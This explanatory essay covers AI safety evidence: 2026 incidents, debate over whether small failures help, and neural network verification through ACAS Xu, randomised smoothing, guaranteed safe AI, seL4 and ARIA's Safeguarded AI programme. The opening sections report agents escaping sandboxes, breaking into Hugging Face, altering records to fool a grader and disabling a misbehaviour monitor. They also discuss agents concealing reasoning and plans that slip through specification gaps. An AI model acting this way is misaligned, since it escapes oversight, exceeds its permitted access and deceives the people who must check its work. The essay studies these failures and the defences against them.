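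The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to go further, with independent researchers tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies address the cause, which could take weeks or months. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI has since opened a pilot programme to METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Inc. Russia reports that the four groups will see experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. But the programme does not let outsiders decide what to examine. Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

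### What changed and what happened again

Both companies accepted delays to their own work. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to security and wrote new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

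OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and restricted their internet access. It now has other models read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. In the most serious cases, staff who receive an alert must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also began rewarding models in training for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping.

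OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from that incident, so this is weak evidence that they would detect a different one.

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published these measures, another agent escaped during a training session. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to the California complaint, the pause lasted only five days. On 21 October, Rao (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had disabled an internal system for monitoring misbehavior. A response that relies heavily on monitoring is unreliable if agents can switch the monitor off.

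Recurrence alone does not prove that the fixes failed, because better monitors reveal escapes that nobody would have noticed in May. Similarly, an airline that encourages its pilots to report mistakes receives more reports even if its flying is getting safer. To show whether the fixes worked, somebody would have to publish the number of escapes per million runs before and after them, for tests of similar difficulty. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the closest figure, but it comes from a single kind of test.

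It is even harder to establish whether a fix works on the next model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic has added a test much like the conditions of July, with a faulty sandbox and no permitted solution. A model may pass because it can resist exploiting the fault, or perhaps because it has learned to recognise that kind of test. Anthropic says that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

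Detection has improved the most of the four conditions, at least inside the two companies. Disclosure has been quick in the best cases and very slow in others. Independent investigation has begun on terms the companies set. Nobody has yet shown that a fix works beyond the case it was made for.

### Whether small failures make a large one less likely

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot". The case for valuing it is that it revealed a weakness while the agents were only pursuing a better test score and people could still shut them down. Developers also learned that agents take on goals from one another, and the incident gave them a reason to spend money on safety that a theoretical argument had not given them. Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, who expect researchers to learn a great deal before the first critical try, would probably count the incident as an example of that learning.

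Developers got this warning partly by luck. Whenever the agents' written reasoning explained why they wanted to alter their records, the aim was to fool the automated grader, and they left the reasoning itself alone. More capable agents that wanted to deceive people could hide their reasoning too, and developers would then see fewer small failures as the danger grew. A year with few incidents could mean either that the fixes had worked or that the agents had become better at concealment.

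Some people in the industry seem to doubt that small failures are enough. Stuart Russell told NDTV that pretty much all the leading AI chief executives have admitted the risk to humanity is enormous, and that in private they say they wish they could stop. According to Russell, one of them called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case. He did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark. The remark also holds only if governments would draw the right lesson from a disaster, but the first Soviet account of Chernobyl blamed the operators. The break-ins have already led to a lawsuit and a criminal investigation without a disaster, though neither sets a rule for what a developer must prove before testing a model.

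Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has collected examples of AI failures for years, argues against causing accidents on purpose, which somebody might be tempted to do if a disaster would be useful. He compares an accident that people survive to a vaccine, because it leaves them less alarmed by the next one. A more basic objection is that an accident large enough to frighten governments would have real victims, and whoever caused it could not be sure of keeping it small. If people learned that it was deliberate, they would also have a reason to dismiss genuine warnings.

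The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further and argue that safety work itself may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not stop her falling, only let her fall from higher up, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

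1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time of the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

They define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the break-ins do not count. They would call OpenAI's better sandboxes "chalk", because the sandboxes let the company move on to more powerful models.

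The first premise carries most of the weight. Suppose that without a safety measure the first failure is certain and kills 10,000 people, while with it any failure comes later and kills all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is then lower with the measure only if it cuts the chance of failure below

10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800,000

Hardly any safety measure could meet that standard. But the calculation leaves out what happens after the first failure. If companies continue after the first 10,000 deaths, the larger disaster is still ahead, and withholding the measure has only added victims. Refusing the chalk helps the climber only if the short fall persuades her to stop climbing, and AI companies stopped for only a few weeks in 2026.

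Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people learn from each failure. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This begs the question by assuming that every climb is the same. Someone who learns from a fall changes how she climbs, perhaps by bringing a rope.

Their other answers are stronger. One is that every safety measure depends on fallible people and institutions, which limits how fast anyone can apply a lesson. OpenAI's experience fits this well, because one team saw the agents' messages in May but the people who handled the July outage did not know about them. Another is that safety needs precision while damage does not, so each gain in safety is harder than the last. They add that even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, safety would sometimes fall behind by chance, and the later a lapse came, the more harm it would do.

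If better containment leads OpenAI to train a more dangerous model sooner than it otherwise would, the total risk could rise even though the containment works as intended. This does not show that OpenAI should have left its sandboxes as they were. A regulator could guard against the added risk by requiring separate safety evidence for each more capable model, as aviation authorities do for each new type of aircraft.

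## What can be proved about a small neural network that prevents aircraft collisions

The best safety evidence a developer could give a regulator would be a mathematical proof, because a proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks. A common test case is ACAS Xu, experimental software that gives a drone turning instructions when another aircraft comes too close.

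### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best instruction for a vast number of situations in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes and might not fit on certified aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. From these it calculates a score for each of five instructions, and the drone follows the one with the lowest score. The instructions are "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the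 five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft are at the same height.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, that many encounters without a collision would support only the claim that the collision rate is below about 1 in 500,000. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) also notes that distances and speeds vary continuously, so simulations cannot rule out a wrong instruction between the simulated cases.

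### A proof by hand

Most of the difficulty comes from the fixed function inside each unit. ACAS Xu uses the *ReLU*, which replaces a negative number by zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Consider a network with two such units and one input *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

*y* = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + ReLU(1 − *x*)

Someone claims that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Checking *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on can't prove this, since *y* might exceed 1.5 between those values.

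The simplest method is to work out the range of each unit. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the left-hand unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand unit's output has the same range. Adding the two upper limits gives *y* ≤ 2, which is true but does not prove the claim. This limit is too high because the left-hand unit reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and the right-hand unit only when *x* is 0.

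Splitting the range of *x* at 0.5 solves the problem. If *x* is at most 0.5, then 2*x* − 1 is never positive and the left-hand unit gives zero, so

*y* ≤ 0 + 1 = 1

If *x* is at least 0.5, then 1 − *x* is at most 0.5, so

*y* ≤ 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

Every possible *x* falls into one of these halves, which completes the proof. Refuting a false claim takes only one example. The claim that *y* never exceeds 0.9 is false, because *x* = 1 gives *y* = 1.

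### Why the work can double with each unit

The split helped because it settled whether the left-hand unit was off (giving zero) or on (passing its number through). Once a verifier, the program that searches for a proof, has settled this for every unit, the network is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But each unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

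Katz and colleagues showed that a shortcut for all networks is unlikely to exist. They started from a well-known type of logical puzzle with many conditions, each of which demands that at least one of three statements be true. The question is whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can check one condition on the statements *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃:

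1 − ReLU(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃)

This gives 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the results for *n* conditions can therefore output *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to find out what any network can output would also solve all such puzzles quickly, along with thousands of equivalent scheduling and routing problems. These problems are called *NP-complete*. A proposed solution is easy to check, here by running the network on it, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a solution, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

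This result concerns the worst case, and a network that steers drones is not a puzzle in disguise. Better bounds can avoid most of the splits. In the example, the graph of ReLU(2*x* − 1) is flat and then rises, and it never goes above the straight line from its first point to its last, which is simply *x*. The right-hand unit is never off, so it equals 1 − *x*. Therefore

*y* ≤ *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1

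This needs no split and gives a better bound than the two halves did. It works because the line, unlike the ranges, still depends on *x*, so the two terms can cancel. Modern verifiers draw such lines for every unit in a network and split only where the bound is still too loose. Once the bound for one part of the input range is good enough, the verifier doesn't need to split that part any further.

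### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, looks for an input that breaks the rule. It starts with a guess in which some units' outputs don't match their inputs, and repairs those units one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. The team found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

They tested ten properties. The table shows six of them.

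| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Much the same | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
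| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 | 5 hours |
| Large difference in height | Never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | – |
| Large difference in height, after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Refuted for 1 | 11 hours |

Reluplex checked one property on one network at a time. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. The runs that finished took about ten days in total. Running time grew steeply with the range of inputs. For one situation, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that changing the inputs by up to 0.01 would not alter the instruction, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

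The 35 refutations in the second row exposed a wrong requirement, which is a failure of validation, rather than a dangerous fault in the networks. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous instruction, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues decided that this was acceptable. The refutation in the last row was more useful because it confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had also shown and that retraining could correct.

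Reluplex rounds its numbers, as most software does. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee the results.

### The state of the art in 2026

These results have since been surpassed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest annual competition for such programs. Three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition.

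Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for an incorrect one. They recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the verifier that came fourth and one from the winner. They usually don't know the right answer, so they can expose a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. However, some of the test networks encode logical puzzles, much like those in the NP-completeness argument, whose answers the organisers know in advance. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, was largely the work of an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code, which its developers used to build it in two months. No incorrect answers are listed for Vibecheck, but its origin is another reason to want verifiers that write out each proof so that a separate program can check it, which the organisers name as a long-term goal.

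Image classifiers are harder to verify than ACAS Xu. The usual requirement is that the network's answer must not change when the brightness of every pixel is altered slightly. Konstantin Kaulen trained several networks to make such proofs easier. One classified 84% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that only 66% of the images would still be classified correctly after any alteration of up to 2 steps in 255 per pixel. A wider network classified 85% correctly, but the verifier could prove this for only 60% and ran out of time on 14%, even with 1,000 seconds per image. A developer may therefore have to choose between a slightly more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

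Two networks that always give the same outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen have written a program that converts a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

### Collisions despite the proofs

Proving that ACAS Xu gives the right instruction in a given situation doesn't prove that the drone will avoid a collision, which depends on a series of instructions and on how the aircraft moves between them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined complete encounters under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that follows instructions immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

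The analysis started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether it could have begun with the intruder out of range. To keep the number of cases finite, the analysis rounded the positions, speeds and angles before feeding them to the networks, which left 1,267,200 groups of near-collisions to trace back. It usually took no more than a minute to find one that also happened with the original networks and no rounding. In one encounter, an intruder was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned the drone back.

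Simulations could easily have missed this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the difference in height was shrinking. They found an average of 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches contained none.

A 32-minute calculation proved the rounded version safe for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof covers only a small part of the conditions the software was designed for. But the method requires only running the networks, and would work for a network of any size or type if it had few enough inputs. ACAS Xu has a handful of inputs, whereas a network that processes small colour photographs has thousands.

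### Guarantees that need less knowledge of the inside

*Randomised smoothing* can deal with many more inputs. It works for networks that sort inputs into classes, for example by recognising road signs. The user adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the most common answer has a probability *p* of more than one half. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change to the picture smaller than

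*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter that answer. Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share *p* of the bell curve lies below, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If *σ* is 0.5 and the network answers "stop" for 90% of the noisy copies, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The proof works because two similar pictures have nearly the same noisy copies, so the network can't answer "stop" for 90% of one set and for less than half of the other.

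The guarantee is statistical because the user must estimate *p* from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the 3/*n* rule supports a *p* of at least 0.99997 with 95% confidence, which makes *R* about 4*σ*. A thousand times as many copies would raise *R* only to about 5.4*σ*. A larger *σ* also increases *R*, but makes the pictures harder to recognise. For text, the noise would have to take another form, such as deleting random words, and deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ladner and colleagues describe a related statistical method, conformal prediction, that also scales better to large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

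Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and prove something about the equipment around it. A *run-time monitor* checks the situation many times a second and hands control to a simple, verified program before the network can cause harm. Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse truck at up to 3 metres per second, and the brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. The truck needs

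*v*²/(2*a*) = 3²/(2 × 1.5) = 3 metres

to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the truck can travel another 0.3 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore apply the brakes as soon as a wall is within 3.3 metres. The proof concerns only the brakes, the distance sensor and a few lines of ordinary code, so it would be the same if the network had a trillion weights.

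A monitor must be able to measure the danger and have a safe action to fall back on. The truck can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its back-up program would have to avoid collisions by itself. For an AI agent, ordinary code can enforce a precise rule, such as a ban on contacting any computer that is not on a list. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to do something similar in July 2026, but the agents found a way round them, so the code that enforces the rule most needs a proof. A monitor for lies would have to judge whether a statement was deceptive, which would probably require another unverified neural network.

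### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Verifiers treat the weights as numbers without meaning. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number in a list.

Suppose each list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. A researcher could prove how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. If the researcher discovers that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to its output, the proof can rely mainly on checking whether the larger of any two numbers gets enough extra attention. There are only 64², or 4,096, pairs to check. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence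 that this kind of understanding shortens proofs.

The method also tests the explanation of how the network works, because a wrong explanation leads to a poor guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for comparing explanations of the same network. A better explanation should give a shorter proof and a guarantee closer to the network's real accuracy. The paper cites later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

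The main obstacle is the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to cover the case where all of these unexplained parts push the answer in the wrong direction. If there are 1,000 of them and each can shift a score by 0.01, the proof must allow for a shift of 10. If their effects were random and independent, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about √1,000 × 0.01, or 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about the typical case, which would not be proofs. Such arguments might be acceptable for predicting average accuracy, but relying on them is a serious weakness if somebody is searching for an input on which the effects add up.

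The proofs covered networks that had a single layer and lacked some standard components of a language model. They were also about average accuracy over many inputs. A network with a proven accuracy of 99% may still fail on one input in a hundred, and the proof need not show which inputs those are.

### Size and specification

AI companies rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2 in 2025. That model has about a trillion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The table compares GPT-3 with networks from the 2026 competition.

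| Network | Weights | How many times larger GPT-3 is |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 13 million |
| Small transformers that classify images | Up to 76,000 | 2.3 million |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | Up to 3.8 million | 46,000 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | Up to 37 million | 4,700 |
| VGGNet16, the largest image classifier | 138 million | 1,300 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims about the database and video networks, so verifiers can handle some networks with tens of millions of weights. But those claims were simple, for example that an estimate would stay within a certain range. The transformers are a fairer comparison because language models are built in the same way, and the researchers who proposed them for the competition deliberately made them shallow and narrow. A language model also accepts far more varied inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000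 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 1,000 items long.

Faster verifiers may narrow this gap, as they did for ACAS Xu, but they can only check a requirement that somebody has written down precisely. For ACAS Xu, this can be done with angles, distances and speeds. The rule about an intruder straight ahead, for example, covers intruders within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the drone's course, at distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and above certain speeds. Everyone can agree on whether a given encounter meets these conditions and whether the network's output was "clear of conflict".

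Kaulen's image classifiers have an equally precise requirement, and the verifier still ran out of time on some of them. The networks in a benchmark called safeNLP have only about 4,000 weights, but their requirement is hard to state. In one version, the network has to recognise when somebody is asking whether they are talking to a machine, because EU law requires a chatbot to answer that question truthfully. The researchers collected such questions and produced many rewordings of each. They used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, which they treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. For each question, they drew the smallest box that contained all its versions and used verifiers to try to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

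This cleverly turns a rule about language into geometry, and Ladner and colleagues suggest that such verified networks could filter what reaches a larger system. But a new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, and the box may include points that belong to unrelated sentences. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

"Do not deceive" is harder still. The sentence "this bridge can carry ten tonnes" may be true, mistaken or a lie, depending on the bridge and on what information the model had. A verifier that checks only the model's input and output text cannot distinguish these cases. We would have to define deception in terms of the model's internal workings, which requires much better interpretability, or describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, as Bak and Tran did for two aircraft in an empty sky.

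## The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing much more of the world mathematically than two aircraft in an empty sky, and requiring a proof of safety before an AI system may act in it. The 17 researchers behind the paper include Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

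They first argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have the burden of showing that their systems are safe, and they doubt that tests alone can do this. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Theory probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since builders also switched from iron to steel and adopted codes and inspections.

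### Three parts and a power grid

The proposal has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), suggests electricity grids as an early use. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and ARIA (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion. An AI controller might decide every half-hour which power stations run and how much power the batteries hold in reserve.

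Power engineers would write the world model with help from AI, and people would review every change. One equation in it would describe the failure of a power station. The remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, falls at roughly

50*P*/(2*E*) hertz per second

where *P* is the lost power and *E* the energy stored in the spinning generators. If a station supplying 1.2 gigawatts fails when *E* is 120 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. Batteries that replace the missing power within two seconds stop the fall at 49.5 hertz. At 48.8 hertz, automatic switches in Britain start cutting off customers.

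Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can allow a whole set of human behaviours, and that the proof must then hold for each of them. For the grid, where nobody can predict exactly when millions of people will put the kettle on, this could mean any demand within a stated range. A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but the proof harder to find, and if the range is too wide no plan will pass.

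The specification involves a choice about acceptable risk, so Dalrymple wants the people affected to help make that choice. In his sample specification, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI system harms somebody who would have been fine if it had done nothing. This would need changes for use on a grid. Without a controller, the grid would fail and harm many people, so even a very bad AI controller might meet the specification. The present control system would be a better baseline. The sample also sets no time period for the limit. If the limit applied to each day, it would allow about one such event every 27 years.

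Engineers would train the controller, a second AI system would search for a proof, and a small conventional program would check it. The theorem might be:

*If the world model is correct, then for every pattern of demand in the stated range, the probability that the frequency falls to 48.8 hertz in the next 24 hours is below 1 in 10,000.*

Suppose the batteries can cover the loss of any one large station but not of two in the same half-hour. There are 20 such stations, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing in any half-hour, independently of the others. With 190 possible pairs and 48 half-hours, the probability for the day is about

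48 × 190 × (1/50,000)² ≈ 1 in 270,000

The plan meets the specification comfortably. But on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London, and an offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station stopped supplying power at almost the same time. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. The wind farm's control system had reacted to the disturbance in a way its owner did not expect. A proof that assumed independent failures would have been valid but would not have prevented the blackout.

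Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* in each time step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. To keep the risk from model errors alone below 1 in 10,000 per day, *ε* has to be about 2 in a million, so the model may be wrong only about once in 27 years. Nobody can confirm that by watching a new controller for a few months. As with the physicists' calculations about colliders, most of the remaining risk is that the argument itself is mistaken.

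The approach allows stronger and weaker versions of each part. The table shows some of the steps that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges rely on their own impressions | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | A full account of everything people might want in any situation |
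| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

A single system can mix them. The grid's batteries and cables could have a much stronger model than its customers.

### Checking the plan instead of the AI

Verifiers for networks such as ACAS Xu prove properties of the network itself, which is far beyond reach for a frontier model. The proposal does not depend on this. Before each action, the controller could submit its plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a checker would reject any plan whose proof was faulty. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) notes that people can demand such proofs even from AI systems they cannot understand.

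This is possible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. People then have to trust that code but not the AI system that wrote the proof.

A grid cannot stop and wait for a proof, so it needs a backup controller that is less efficient but known to be safe. Dalrymple describes a method that works like this:

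1. Before the AI's plan takes effect, the verifier must show that the backup could still keep the grid safe afterwards.
2. If no valid proof arrives in time, the backup takes over.
3. The backup can cope at that moment, because the proof for the previous plan covered the state the grid is now in.

So if the backup can handle the starting state, it can handle every later state, whatever the AI proposes. The warehouse truck's monitor works the same way, with the brakes as its backup.

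The guarantee covers only actions that go through the checker. That may be enough for a controller that can only set the output of power stations and batteries. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face found routes that OpenAI had not intended them to have. A chatbot's safety is harder still to guarantee, because the harm its answer does depends on what the reader does next. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice would need either a very detailed model of the world or a reliable way to find out what the AI believes. Neither exists for today's frontier models.

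Tegmark and Omohundro make a stronger claim, that proof is the only path to guaranteed safe, controlled AGI. They distinguish between AGI turning out to be safe and humanity having extremely high confidence that it is. If a guarantee means a proof, their claim is nearly true by definition, and it does not show that other methods cannot make AI safe enough. Airliners are very safe even though no proof covers the whole aircraft. However, engineers achieved this partly by learning from crashes, which would not be possible after an AI failure that humanity could not recover from.

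Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more cautious. It presents proof as one of several complementary approaches. It also describes another possible way to get a guarantee, which is to extract a readable program from a trained network and prove that the program is safe.

### What a real proof bought

The seL4 kernel is one of the best examples of what a proof can achieve. A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides which programs may use the memory and the processor. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its C code meets its specification.

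Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that built the kernel, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in it. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and about 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself. At 12 person-years per 7,500 lines, verifying the Linux kernel's more than 30 million lines would take about 48,000 person-years.

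This work protected seL4 against whole classes of error. The proof rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, and memory leaks, in which it never gives memory back. An attacker cannot trigger these errors with an unusual input, because the proof covers all inputs. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's revised plan of May 2026, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attack in a US defence research programme whose test vehicles included a helicopter.

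seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also sets out the proof's limits. The proof assumes that the hardware works as advertised and that the assembly code correctly manages the processor's fast temporary memory. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Attackers can exploit such assumptions. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the next, changing data that no program was allowed to touch. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people have hacked formally verified systems through physical weaknesses of this kind.

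The developers have since removed some of the assumptions. They extended the proof to the binary code the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and they proved that the specification implies certain security properties. They still warn that users may expect things of the kernel that nobody has proved.

All this was for a program whose world model describes a single computer, while an AI controller for a power grid would need a world model that included the weather.

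### Proofs that AI systems write

Ammann argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it. She hopes AI can also take over the work of writing proofs, which has historically grown faster than the size of the system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat during training than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That would be useful for training models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

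AI systems have become good at writing mathematical proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. The release shows that AI can write machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems, but it does not measure how much less work it now takes to verify an operating system. The safety of a real system also depends on physical conditions, such as faults in memory chips or lightning strikes, that do not affect a theorem about numbers.

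For software, the saving is still mostly unproven. The December 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page presents it as a hypothesis that AI can make verified defences against cyberattacks practical at scale. ARIA wants teams to build such software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each system. It has not yet announced which teams it will fund, so it has no results to compare with seL4's 12 person-years.

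Even if proofs took no effort to produce, someone would still have to write the specification and the world model. Suppose an AI controller has to keep the grid's frequency above 48.8 hertz. It could disconnect half the country whenever the frequency began to fall, and prove that this would keep the frequency above the limit. The engineers would have to notice that they had forgotten to forbid this. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to examine them carefully.

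Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help people choose between proposed specifications by finding situations in which two of them give different answers and asking people which answer they want. But a proof checker cannot tell whether a world model has left out the effect of lightning on a wind farm. An AI system that searches hard for a plan that passes the check may also be the first to find such a gap, so a specification like a bridge code, which would be adequate for an honest designer, may not be adequate for that system.

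### How Britain's programme changed course

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in April 2024. The Next Web (2024) reported a budget of £59 million and a plan for a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA hoped the programme would produce at least one real demonstration, perhaps in grid balancing or supply chains.

Dalrymple's larger aim was political. He argued that countries might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if doing so delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and made the world safe within 15 years. He based these figures on a simplified model of the choices facing competing countries.

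The first large grants went to mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects has 22 theory teams, whose job was to define a common language for world models, specifications and proofs.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, shortly before the deadline for applications. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to adapt frontier models for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple said he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants, because he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to its software tools.

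The programme then dropped its planned second phase of applications in physical systems such as power grids. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong. Ammann took over as director and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In her plan, Ammann also concedes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

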